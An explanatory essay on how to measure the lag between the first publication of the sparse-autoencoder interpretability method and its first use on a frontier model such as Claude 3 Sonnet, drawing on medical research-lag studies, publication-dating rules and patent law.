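# Dating the first publication of an interpretability method and its first application to a frontier model

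## What a lag figure measures and why its definition matters

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining what happens inside it. Researchers often show a method on a small network, where they can check it cheaply, and later apply it to one of the largest or most capable models. People quote the time in between as a lag. For example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's study of its commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet, begins with the team's earlier result on a very small research network, which it dates to "eight months ago".

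The eight-month figure correctly measures the time between two papers from one team, but it is misleading when quoted as the answer to a wider question. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported the small-network result on October 4, 2023, and the Claude 3 Sonnet paper is dated May 21, 2024. The gap is 230 days, or about 7.6 months, which the team rounded up. Because the count ignores the work that preceded each paper, it does not give the time between the method first working on the small network and first working on Claude. It also does not start from the method's first appearance anywhere, since Templeton and colleagues credit several other groups with similar work. And Anthropic released the version of Claude 3 Sonnet in question on March 4, 2024, so 152 of the 230 days had passed before the public could use the model.

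A lag is the time from a stated start event to a stated end event:

$$\text{lag} = t_{\text{end}} - t_{\text{start}}$$

For an interpretability method, the start event is the dated event that one takes as the method's first publication. The end event is the dated event that one takes as its first application to a frontier model, meaning a model among the most advanced at a stated date under a stated rule. The subtraction is trivial, and nearly all the difficulty lies in five choices that fix the two dates:

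- Which document counts as the first publication. A forum post, a laboratory's web page, a preprint (a paper posted on a public server without peer review) and a conference paper can carry the same result under different dates.
- Which earlier work counts as the same method. Most methods have ancestors, and a generous reading can move the start event back by years.
- Which model counts as frontier. Anthropic described Claude 3 Sonnet as its medium-sized model, so a strict rule might exclude it.
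- How much of the model the method must cover. The 2024 study looked at one place, halfway through the network.
- Whether unpublished use counts. A developer can use a method internally for months before telling anyone, or never tell.

### Layers, activations and sparse autoencoders

Claude and most other current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it (drawing partly on the vectors of other tokens) and adds the result back in. A one-layer transformer does this once and a production model does it many times, though Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a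 prediction of the next token. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

Researchers use an interpretability method to work out which concepts a model's activations or weights represent, or which internal steps produce an output. A single number in the residual stream rarely represents a single concept. Templeton and colleagues start from two hypotheses about why. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activation space. The superposition hypothesis holds that the network uses almost perpendicular directions, which lets it represent more concepts than the space has dimensions. If both are right, interpreting a model requires finding a very large set of directions, only a few of which matter for any given token.

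A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate two-layer network that learns to recover those directions. Its encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and produces a much longer list of non-negative numbers $f_i(x)$, one for each of $F$ features, most of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector as a weighted sum of feature directions $d_i$, plus a constant $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

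Training adjusts both layers to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert_2\right]$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones. The sum is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Multiplying each $f_i(x)$ by the length of its direction $d_i$ prevents the SAE from avoiding the penalty by shrinking every $f_i(x)$ and stretching every $d_i$ to compensate, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. If training goes well, a person can look at the texts that activate a feature and recognise what they have in common.

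An SAE of this kind is trained on activations from a single site in the model, such as the residual stream at one layer. Applying SAEs to a model involves collecting activations at the chosen site, training the SAE, checking whether its features mean anything, and writing up the result. Each step has its own date, and outsiders usually learn only the date of the write-up.

### Seventeen years in medicine

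Medical researchers have worried for decades about how long findings take to reach patients, and they have studied their lag figures far more closely than anyone has studied those of interpretability. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers that quantified the delay and found few that they could compare. Some of the studies measured from ethical approval, others from a patent, the synthesis of a chemical or the publication of a trial. The endpoint was a guideline in one study, market approval in another, and elsewhere the point at which a paper became highly cited.

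Three studies nonetheless arrived at 17 years, though each measured a different interval. *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*, a 2000 review by Balas and Boren, reported 17 years as the average time from original research to clinical practice. Grant and colleagues traced five advances in newborn care back through four generations of cited papers, and three of the five took 17 years (the others took 13 and 21). Wratschko's 2009 book on the pharmaceutical industry gave a range of 10 to 17 years from drug discovery to market. Morris and colleagues suspected that the figures agreed partly because citation indexes and human memory reach back only so far, which limits how long a lag researchers can observe.

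Software engineering also has a 17-year figure. Pfleeger (1999), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, describes a 1985 study by Redwine and Riddle that followed technologies from the formulation of a concept to the point where popularization could begin. The mean time was 17 years, with a range from 11 to 23. She adds that they were imprecise about what a "technology" was, and their cases included the Unix operating system, structured programming and a US Air Force regulation.

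The medical figure looks less solid given how Balas and Boren calculated it. They took nine clinical procedures, including flu vaccination and mammography, and divided each one's current rate of use by the years since its landmark trial. On average, use had grown by 3.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, a procedure takes 15.6 years to go from zero to 50 percent use, and the rest of the figure comes from steps before the trial's publication. Balas and Boren chose the 50 percent threshold, and they questioned whether it was acceptable. Redwine and Riddle had used 40 and 70 percent as their two marks of popularization. With those thresholds, the same calculation gives 12.5 and 21.9 years, a difference of more than nine years from the choice of end event alone.

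Morris and colleagues raised a different objection. Sources put the time for published evidence to reach reviews and textbooks at 6 to 13 years, and the total of 17 used the low end. Allowing for the high end, they wrote, moves the estimate to 23. This correction seems doubtful, because the stages of a lag can be added up only if each was measured independently. Balas and Boren had not measured the next stage, from textbooks to practice, separately. They got it by subtracting 6.3 years from the 15.6, which left 9.3. Had they put the textbook stage at 13 years, the same subtraction would have left 2.6, and the total would not have changed.

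Later citations of the number left out such details. The National Academies' *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), an influential American policy report, cited the review for a lag of "about 15 to 20 years" between the discovery of better treatments and routine care, without mentioning the 50 percent threshold. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, checked 135 recent articles that cite the review and found that 77 repeat the 17-year figure. They argue that the review does not support the figure as a blanket statement.

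Lag figures are also used to estimate the return on research spending. A 2008 study of British cardiovascular research, which Morris and colleagues describe, assumed a lag of 17 years and estimated that the health gains amounted to a return of 9 percent a year on the money spent. The estimate rose to 13 percent with a lag of 10 years and fell to 6 percent with a lag of 25. So a funder's view of whether the research paid off can depend on a number that nobody has measured well. *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research* later used a lag of 15 years in the same kind of calculation. Eight of those years were the mean age of the papers that clinical guidelines cite. The other seven, taken from the 2008 study, were an estimate of the time before publication and after recommendation. The cancer study describes its alternative lags of 10 and 20 years as "arbitrarily selected".

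### Several dated events in place of two

Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, tried to fix the method. The team included two of the three people who wrote the 2011 review. They marked several dated events along each treatment's path rather than choosing a single start and end. They began with nearly 200 candidate events, cut them to about 130, and ended with 11 "calibration points". Each event had to matter for understanding the lag, be findable in generally available information and, as far as possible, have an unambiguous date. The 11 include the funding proposal, recruitment of the first patient, the main publication, the patent, regulatory approval, first routine use and adoption as standard practice.

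Hanney and colleagues placed these events on parallel tracks because stages of research overlap. For example, one study of screening for abdominal aortic aneurysms (dangerous swellings of the body's main artery) ran from 1984 until it reported in 1991, but the large trial that followed it began in 1989. They counted the earlier stage as five years instead of seven, because adding up the full stages would count two years twice.

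Hanney and colleagues' case on smoking shows how much the choice of events can change the total. The United Kingdom's ban on television advertising came 26 years after the first evidence linking smoking to ill health, and a widespread advertising ban came 54 years after it. Measuring from the first evidence on passive smoking to widespread bans gives 39 years. The other cases ran from 18 to 49 years. Hanney and colleagues concede that the choice of start point is somewhat arbitrary, although it greatly affects the result. They also recommend calling the neutral quantity "time elapsed" and reserving "lag" for delays that someone could and should have avoided. In AI, "lag" has come to mean the neutral quantity, and the definition above follows that usage, so a long lag does not imply fault.

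### What carries over to software

Much of the medical practice transfers directly. Researchers reporting an interpretability lag can name both events and list several candidate dates for each, so that a reader who prefers another rule can recalculate the lag. *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach Clinical Practice?* (Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues, 2026), a study plan that has no results yet, offers a template that would need little change. The lag starts on the earliest date a trial's results became public in any form, whether article, preprint or registry entry, and ends with the first published recommendation that uses those results. The plan specifies in advance that if a source gives only a month, the date is assumed to be the 15th. It also includes a marker for cases where the end event has not yet happened. Those lags are censored, meaning they are known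 only to exceed a certain length.

Hanney and colleagues could date their two drug cases well because patent filings and drug approvals have exact dates. Court records of patent disputes filled some of the gaps. Interpretability methods go through no clinical trials, and no regulator approves them for use on a model. The closest equivalent to an approval date is usually the developer's own announcement, and the developer chooses when to make it. Outsiders can seldom date a method's first use independently, because most methods need access to a model's activations, which developers of proprietary models rarely grant.

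The two fields also measure lag to different endpoints. Balas and Boren's 17 years end when use reaches half of its possible level, while an interpretability lag ends at the first application. Setting eight months beside 17 years therefore compares a first try with wide adoption. A closer medical counterpart is the time from discovery to the first research on humans, which ranged from 0 to 17 years in the cases that Hanney and colleagues examined.

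Publication delays matter more when the lag being measured is short. Balas and Boren cite a finding that papers in 1992 averaged 206 days between acceptance and publication. That is about 3 percent of a 17-year lag, which a medical researcher can reasonably ignore, but 90 percent of the 230 days between Anthropic's two papers. Publication dates in AI can differ by more than that, even for one paper. Templeton and colleagues' preprint of the Claude 3 Sonnet study, which still begins with the words "eight months ago", is from May 2026, two years after the web version.

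## Forum post, laboratory web page, preprint or conference paper: which date counts as publication

Many interpretability results, like the Claude 3 Sonnet study, become public more than once, and any of these appearances can mark the start or end of a lag. The table lists the six usual ones in roughly the order they happen, though code often comes out with the preprint and few results go through all six.

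| Event | Who records the date | Can the text change afterwards? | What the date is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | The forum's software | Yes, usually under the original date | Some version was public that day |
| Laboratory web article | The laboratory | Yes, the laboratory controls the page | The laboratory gives this as the date; an outside archive's copy can support it |
| Preprint | The preprint server | Authors can add versions, but the old ones stay available | The server had this exact text by that day |
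| Workshop paper | The organisers | Often, since many workshops have no formal proceedings | A committee had accepted some version by then |
| Conference or journal paper | The publisher | Rarely, and then through a correction | Reviewers had accepted the work |
| Code release | The author's computer for each change, the hosting site for the upload | Yes, and the owner can rewrite the history | The code existed, though perhaps not in public |

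Preprints leave the best record. arXiv, the server that most AI researchers use, keeps every version of a paper with its submission time, so anyone can check what the paper contained on a given day. Papers become public a day or a few days after submission, but the delay rarely matters. Errors arise when people attach the date of the first version to the text of the latest. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audits how far published AI evaluations trail the best available models. Its first version became public on May 5, 2026, but the current text is dated September and discusses another preprint that appeared on September 10. A reader who gave that discussion the May date would place it four months before the preprint it discusses.

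Formal publication dates can instead be too late, because publishers often put an article online before the issue it belongs to. One paper in Gringras and Salahshoor's collection has a publication date of November 2026, later than the date on the audit.

Years in reference lists are even less reliable. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, cite an early forum report on SAEs as a 2023 work, although it appeared in December 2022. Later researchers also give different years for the conference version of that paper. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) lists it under 2023, and *Dictionary Learning* (2025) lists it under 2024, the year the conference took place. The earlier year may come from the conference's public reviewing site, where submissions were already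 visible in 2023.

### A web article first and a preprint later

Anthropic's interpretability team publishes on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The team explains there that it would once have submitted its interactive articles to Distill, an online journal, but Distill had gone on hiatus. The site's index lists full papers alongside informal notes and collections of small updates, with only a month for each. Without the day, measurements of short lags are somewhat less accurate. The medical study plan by Alper and colleagues assumes the 15th when only the month is known. Applying that rule to the team's two SAE papers gives a lag of 213 days instead of 230.

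*Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared on the web on May 21, 2024, and on arXiv on May 28, 2026, 737 days later. Taking the date from arXiv, or from a database that relies on it, places the study two years too late and increases the lag from *Towards Monosemanticity* from 230 days to 967. Claude 3 Sonnet had been public for 78 days when the web article came out and was 815 days old when the preprint did. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7, which Gringras and Salahshoor count among the leading models of May 2026. A rule that classes Claude 3 Sonnet as a frontier model in 2024 would probably exclude it in 2026, and the study would then no longer count as an end event.

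A reader who opens the preprint can avoid misdating the work to 2026, but a program that collects only submission dates would miss the evidence. Templeton and colleagues kept the words "HTML version" and the 2024 date on the title page, and they ask readers to cite the 2024 web article. They also kept a footnote describing Claude 3 Sonnet as the exact model in production at the time of writing, which makes sense only with the earlier date. The preprint has an abstract that the web article lacks, but it describes the same three SAEs, so the experiments give no reason to use the later date.

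The same thing had happened before, with a shorter delay, to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study of parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns. The web article is dated March 8, 2022, and the preprint followed 200 days later, on September 24. Here too the preprint's title page carries the date of the web article, along with a recommendation to read the web version instead. Because the delays for two papers from the same team were 200 and 737 days, one cannot correct arXiv dates by subtracting a typical delay and has to look up each paper.

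### A preprint first and a conference later

Cunningham and colleagues took the more traditional route, posting their paper on arXiv in September 2023. They presented it as a poster that December at a workshop of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and it appeared at ICLR, another large conference, in May 2024. The workshop's page and the ICLR proceedings page both omit the day.

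The three versions differ in small ways. The proceedings list the authors in a new order, as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), so someone searching by first author could count one paper as two. The workshop abstract omits a claim, found in the preprint and the conference version, about pinpointing the features responsible for a particular behaviour. Dating that claim, rather than the paper as a whole, requires checking which version first contained it.

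The date of the latest revision can also mislead. One version of the preprint is dated October 4, 2023, the day *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared. A reader using that version would conclude that the two groups published on the same day, although Cunningham and colleagues had published first.

The preprint took eight months to become a conference paper, about as long as the entire lag that Templeton and colleagues quote. ICLR 2024 ended ten days before *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out. Counting from the conference paper to the web article, SAEs went from first publication to a production model in about two weeks, which is plainly not what happened. Hoagy Cunningham, the preprint's first author, also co-wrote *Scaling Monosemanticity*, so Anthropic's team hardly needed to wait for the proceedings.

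### How old a model is by the time a paper appears

The type of publication also affects how current the studied model looks. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, audited 40 evaluations of generative AI that appeared between July 18, 2025 and July 17, 2026, and counted the days from the release of the newest model each one tested to the appearance of the paper. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. The one laboratory report came out after 49 days. *Scaling Monosemanticity* would have an ordinary lag of 78 days if dated by its web article, but a longer lag than all but one of the 40 if dated by its preprint.

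These medians describe little beyond the sample. Iacono chose the papers deliberately to cover a wide range of tasks and types of publication, and found candidates with the help of an AI system. Iacono used no fixed search string or second coder, and the coding rules changed during the work. Iacono therefore warns against using the results to estimate how common old models are in the field. Three preprints in the sample, all posted on July 15, 2026, were exceptions to the general pattern, and the newest models they tested were 455 to 722 days old.

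The preprint figure also depends on a dating choice, because Iacono dated each preprint by the version audited. For DevBench, a code generation benchmark, that was the third version, from May 2026, and the newest model it tested was 22 days old. DevBench first appeared in January, so its first version must have tested older models. Dating preprints by their first version would therefore mean auditing different experiments.

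Model age at publication combines the time from the model's release to the test with the time from the test to publication, so the difference between 395 and 56 days is not a direct measure of the delay that journals add. One of the audited articles, by Cheung and Zhang, tested GPT-4o on October 25, 2024 and appeared on February 11, 2026, when the model was 639 days old. Of those days, 474 passed between the test and publication. The other 165 passed before the test, so faster publication would not have removed them.

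A much larger study attributes most of the difference in lag between preprints and randomised trials to which models researchers chose. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, mapped 11,628 records in PubMed, a database of medical literature. The median preprint had tested a model released one quarter earlier, and the median trial had tested one released seven quarters earlier. Among papers that named a model family still under development, trials and preprints had almost the same lag. Trials had a longer lag overall mainly because 62 percent of them had tested a discontinued family, compared with 16 percent of preprints.

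This result is weaker than it looks, partly because only 22 trials named a family still under development. More importantly, Bin Tareaf and colleagues appear to date a family by its latest release before the paper came out, since they describe the opposite assumption, that every study used the earliest release, as a pessimistic check. If so, a trial that tested the first GPT-4 and took two years to publish would get the release date of a later GPT-4 model. That would hide much of the delay the comparison was supposed to detect, so the main analysis would find similar lags even if trials take longer.

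Gringras and Salahshoor tried to avoid the problem by measuring from the date of testing, but only 18.4 percent of the papers whose full text they could examine give that date. For the others, they generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. They compared the best model tested in each paper with the best model available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Assuming no delay between testing and publication raises the median to 14.84, and assuming a full year lowers it to 3.83.

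The gap remains under every assumption they tried, but its size varies almost fourfold with a number that the papers do not report. In the 746 papers with a stated test date and a scored model, the median was 3.52. The 180-day figure could still be right, because papers that report their dates may differ in other ways. For example, medical papers give a test date far more often than coding papers.

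### Three possible rules

One rule is to take the earliest public timestamp of any kind, because a lag should run from when other people could first learn of the method to when they could first learn of its use on a frontier model. They can learn of either from a forum post or web article as well as from a journal. The main objection is that the author often controls both the timestamp and the text. A laboratory could backdate a page, or expand a thin announcement into a full paper without changing the date. Web archives help, but an archived copy shows only that the page was public by a certain day, and it may have been up for weeks before that.

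A stricter rule uses the date of the earliest fixed, citable version, usually a preprint. Anyone can then check exactly what the authors had claimed by that date, which matters when two groups both say they were first. But this rule dates *Scaling Monosemanticity* to May 2026, two years after people began reading and citing it. Accepting web articles that have a dated copy in an outside archive would fix this. The rule would then give nearly the same dates as the earliest public timestamp, at least for well-known laboratories whose pages are archived often.

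The third rule uses the date of the earliest peer-reviewed version. By then someone other than the authors has judged the work, which seems important if the start event is meant to be the date a method was shown to work, rather than merely proposed. But the timing of review depends on the conference calendar, and some influential interpretability work is never peer reviewed. Neither version of *Scaling Monosemanticity* names a journal or conference, so its lag is censored under this rule, and that lag had already passed two years when the preprint appeared. The rule also leaves open whether a workshop counts, since workshops usually review papers more lightly. For Cunningham and colleagues, that decision moves the start event by five months.

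The earliest public timestamp seems the best default for measuring lags. Researchers in this field start using a method when they hear about it, and the case of Cunningham suggests that they don't wait for the proceedings. Web pages can be edited after they are posted, but an archived copy or a reader's comment from the time can often resolve that concern. A 2026 preprint date, however, gives no information about 2024. Peer review is still useful to report, as a separate fact next to the lag.

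### What patent courts count as a publication

The default still needs a definition of "public", and patent law has a well-developed one. In the United States, an inventor cannot patent something that an earlier "printed publication" describes. Courts count a document as a printed publication, whether or not it was printed, if interested people with ordinary skill in the field could have found it with reasonable diligence.

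That standard can be easy to meet. In *In re Hall* (1986), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, accepted a doctoral thesis with a single catalogued copy in a university library in Freiburg. In *In re Klopfenstein* (2004), the same court accepted a poster that researchers had displayed at a conference for about two and a half days without handing out copies.

On the other hand, putting a file on a server may not count as publication. In *SRI International v. Internet Security Systems* (2008), a paper had been on a company's file server for seven days so that reviewers could fetch it. The lower court treated this as publication, but the Federal Circuit sent the question back because it was unclear whether the public could have found the file. In *Acceleration Bay v. Activision Blizzard* (2018), the Federal Circuit upheld a finding that a technical report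 on a university website had not been published, because visitors had no reliable way to search for it.

Under this test, an interpretability method would count as published on the day it appeared in a post on a well-read forum, an article on Anthropic's site or a workshop poster. A conference submission that only the reviewers could read would not count, and neither would a memo that circulates only within a laboratory. ICLR submissions would count because everyone can see them. A code repository that is technically open, but that nobody has announced or linked to, resembles the file server in the SRI case and might or might not count.

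Under patent law, a publication can block a patent only if it describes the invention well enough for a skilled reader to make it. By analogy, a laboratory that announces it has found features in its newest model, without explaining how, has not yet published a method. This requirement fits start events better than end events. A short but specific statement that a team trained SAEs on a named model may be adequate evidence of an application, even if nobody outside the team could repeat the work.

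Patent courts only need to know whether a document was public before a cut-off date. In *Hall*, the library's usual cataloguing routine showed that the thesis had been available well before the cut-off, so the exact day did not matter. By contrast, a 30-day error would change a 230-day lag by 13 percent, so a reported lag should either rest on more precise dating evidence than a court needs or be given as a range.

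### The same kind of event at both ends

Whatever the rule, it has to apply to both dates. Let $\delta$ be the delay between a result's first public appearance and the event that someone uses to date it. Then:

$$\text{measured lag} = \text{lag between first appearances} + \delta_{\text{end}} - \delta_{\text{start}}$$

Starting from Cunningham and colleagues' conference paper makes $\delta_{\text{start}}$ about eight months, and ending with Anthropic's web article makes $\delta_{\text{end}}$ zero. This mismatch produces the two-week lag. Starting instead from the web version of *Towards Monosemanticity* and ending with the preprint of *Scaling Monosemanticity* lengthens the lag by 737 days.

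The delays may not cancel even when both dates come from the same type of document. Cunningham and colleagues' preprint was the first public version of their paper, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared on arXiv two years after it was first made public. The interval between the two preprints, about 32 months, includes that two-year delay. "The same kind of event" therefore has to mean events that played the same role in making the work known. A preprint can be matched with a web article if each was the first public version, and a peer-reviewed paper should be matched only with another peer-reviewed paper.

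## Which earlier work counts as the same method

Dating a method requires deciding which document first described it, as well as a rule for dating documents. This decision is hard for SAEs because the method that Templeton and colleagues applied to Claude 3 Sonnet combines several older ideas with separate histories: an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty, language model activations as its data, and the aim of separating features in superposition. The oldest of these ideas goes back to the 1990s.

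### From photographs to word vectors

The common ancestor is sparse coding, also called dictionary learning. It represents each item in a dataset as a weighted sum of a few elements from a large learned dictionary. In 1996 and 1997, the vision researchers Bruno Olshausen and David Field published studies that applied it to small patches of nature photographs. The learned elements were short edges at particular positions and angles, similar to the patterns that some cells in the visual cortex respond to.

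Twenty years later, other researchers applied the idea to word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that earlier language systems assigned to words regardless of context. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) found that the vector for a word with several meanings is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the separate senses, and that sparse coding can approximately recover those sense vectors. They describe the senses as lying in "linear superposition", wording similar to that of recent papers on SAEs. *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017) reports that Arora and colleagues used a dictionary of 2,000 elements, with five for each word.

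Bricken and colleagues credit Subramanian and colleagues (2017) with using an SAE to find linear factors in word vectors. *xSense* (2018), a study of generating definitions for word senses, took its sparse component from that work. It also equated the decoder columns with the dictionary elements of Arora and colleagues, so the link between SAEs and sparse coding was explicit by 2018.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues, including Olshausen, returned to sparse coding without an encoder in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (2019) and used it to show what word vectors contain. In one such decomposition, the vector for "apple" is a sum of factors for fruit, dessert, organisms and mobile technology, plus a remainder.

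### Dictionary learning on a transformer

In March 2021 a team that again included Olshausen moved from word vectors to a transformer. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, studied BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018. They collected activations from all 12 layers and learned one dictionary for the whole set, on the grounds that each layer adds to what the earlier layers have computed. For an activation vector $x$, a dictionary $\Phi$ and coefficients $\alpha$, they looked for the values that minimise

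$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x-\Phi\alpha\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_1,\qquad \alpha\ge 0$$

Both terms have counterparts in the SAE loss, but Yun and colleagues used no encoder. They found the coefficients for each batch of activations by running an iterative algorithm for 1,000 steps.

Some of the resulting dictionary elements were easy to interpret. One responded to the word "left" when it meant "departed". By the fourth layer, a classifier using only this element's coefficient separated the verb from other uses of "left" with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5 percent, compared with 96.3 percent for a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech. Another element detected unit conversions in parentheses, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". At layer 10, 95.5 percent of its 200 top-activating examples fitted this pattern, compared with none at layer 6.

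Yun and colleagues presented this work as a visualization tool meant to supplement probing, in which researchers train a small classifier on a model's activations to detect a property chosen in advance. Dictionary learning can find patterns that nobody thought to look for.

### Sparse autoencoders on synthetic data and small models

*Toy Models of Superposition*, which Anthropic published in September 2022, proposed a new use for dictionary learning, which was to find the features of a model that has superposition. According to Bricken and colleagues, this was one of three strategies the paper named. The others were building models without superposition and combining the two approaches.

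Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, tested the dictionary approach that December at Conjecture, an AI safety company. They began with synthetic data because the correct features of real activations are unknown. They generated twice as many random feature directions as the data had dimensions and added a few of them together to make each activation vector. They then trained an SAE on these vectors alone to see whether it recovered the directions. To score it, they matched each true feature with the most similar learned one and averaged the similarities.

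The SAE recovered the true features almost completely. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought it might reconstruct the data well with the wrong features. The SAE worked over almost a tenfold range of penalty weights, and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary.

Sharkey and colleagues then trained SAEs on their own six-layer language model. They didn't know the model's true features, so they relied on indirect signs, such as whether dictionaries of different sizes learned the same features. On synthetic data, the dictionaries agreed best when the smaller one was the right size, but on the language model they often disagreed, and the researchers could not tell whether they had found the model's features. They also warned that the method might take more compute than training the model itself.

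In April 2023 the same three researchers posted slides titled *Minor sparse coding update*, on work done mainly in January and February. They had cut the width of the language model's residual stream from 256 numbers to 16 and kept its six layers. The dictionaries now behaved more as they had on synthetic data. The slides describe a random sample of 31 features, some of them clear, such as commas after numbers or Greek letters. The researchers marked six as polysemantic (responding to unrelated things) or possibly so. They had not yet compared the features with neurons or random directions, but listed this among the next steps.

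Cunningham and colleagues made that comparison in their September 2023 preprint, using Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two public language models with about 70 million and 410 million parameters. They had GPT-4 write a description of each feature and measured how well a language model could predict the feature's activations from the description. SAE features in the residual stream scored higher than single dimensions of the stream, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions. The advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last.

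The October paper by Bricken and colleagues used a smaller model but far more data. They trained SAEs on the activations of the 512 neurons in the MLP of a one-layer transformer. They used 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of up to 131,072 features, though they focused on one with 4,096. So the models did not get steadily larger from one paper to the next.

### How the later papers credit the earlier ones

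Cunningham and colleagues say they build on the December 2022 report, whose lead author, Lee Sharkey, is also one of their co-authors. They call their approach similar to Yun and colleagues' and describe the underlying problem as equivalent to sparse dictionary learning, citing Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper. Sharkey and colleagues had cited Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper for the same idea, so the oldest candidate could be dated to either year.

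Bricken and colleagues give the fullest history. They trace the work on word vectors and write that Sharkey and colleagues "deserve credit" for concentrating on SAEs while Anthropic was pursuing several approaches. The December report thanks Trenton Bricken for comments, so the two groups were in contact.

However, the summary by Bricken and colleagues is not reliable enough to date the method. They write that the December experiment found a large set of features in a one-layer transformer, but the report of that experiment describes a six-layer model and leaves open whether the SAE had found real features. Anyone relying on the summary would date the first success on a trained model to December 2022, at least four months too early. Bricken and colleagues also write that Yun and colleagues found fewer features than the space had dimensions, but Yun and colleagues describe their method as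 typically using more. This matters because some readers would accept only a method that can find more features than dimensions.

In a later comment reviewing his own report, Sharkey wrote that both 2023 papers used the method it had identified, or a slight modification of it, and guessed that the report had saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months. If he is right, other researchers would soon have reached the same point without it. Another commenter mistook the report for a reproduction of Anthropic's results, until Sharkey pointed out that it came first. Credit in later papers and discussions can help identify candidates for the start event, but someone still has to read each one and check what it did.

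### Proposal, synthetic success and success on a trained model

Even if the method is defined as using an SAE to resolve superposition, at least three events could count as its start. Anthropic proposed dictionary learning for this purpose in September 2022, Sharkey and colleagues showed that an SAE worked on synthetic data in December 2022, and SAEs succeeded on a trained model in 2023.

A lag measured from the proposal includes the time it took to find out whether the idea worked. That is useful to know, but proposals are easy to make and many fail. *Toy Models of Superposition* also suggested building models without superposition, and Bricken and colleagues later concluded that this would not give them interpretable neurons. They trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and found that a neuron could still respond to several unrelated features, because this gave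 better predictions than responding to one feature and ignoring the rest. That proposal may never be applied to a frontier model, and an average over only the proposals that were would leave it out.

The synthetic result is easier to date, though whether it was the first depends on how narrowly one defines it. Sharkey and colleagues mention independent 2022 work by Whittington and colleagues showing that autoencoders can recover known features under certain constraints, including sparsity. They also cite a textbook proof that methods with a sparsity penalty can recover the underlying features. Neither was an attempt to interpret a language model. The synthetic result also seems a poor starting point for measuring how long the method took to scale up, because the method did not clearly work on the first small language model that Sharkey and colleagues tried. Sharkey later suspected that they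 had not trained those SAEs for long enough.

The first success on a trained model is the closest match for the end event, since both are successes of the same kind, but it is hard to decide how much success is enough. The slides of April 30, 2023 showed some recognisable features in a tiny model, without a baseline. A forum post of July 17, 2023, which Bricken and colleagues credit to Hoagy Cunningham, reported that SAE features in a six-layer model were substantially more interpretable than neurons. The preprint and Anthropic's article followed in September and October. The July post seems the best choice for a reader who wants evidence that the method beat an alternative, and the April slides for one who needs only a first sign that it worked.

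### Three tests of identity

These dates assume that Yun and colleagues, and the researchers who studied word vectors, used a different method. That assumption needs testing, and there are three plausible tests. Each compares an earlier work with the method in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

**Same objective function.** Olshausen and Field pass roughly, and Yun and colleagues pass if the test concerns only what the training minimises. An SAE minimises the same kind of sum, but computes the coefficients in one step:

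$$\alpha = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are the encoder's learned weights and constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Bricken and colleagues prefer an encoder to an iterative algorithm for two reasons. It scales to very large datasets, and it may be a better match for the model. An iterative algorithm might extract features that the model itself cannot, whereas an encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers. The second reason suggests that the encoder is part of the method, rather than just a shortcut for solving the older problem. Requiring an encoder excludes the work of Yun and colleagues but includes the 2017 SAE on word vectors.

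The test should also allow for some differences in notation. Bricken and colleagues fix the length of every feature direction at one, which makes their penalty a special case of the one Templeton and colleagues use. Sharkey and colleagues divide their penalty by the number of features, which only rescales $\lambda$ when the dictionary size is fixed. Sharkey later called this "pretty silly" because it made the settings harder to tune, but it did not create a different method.

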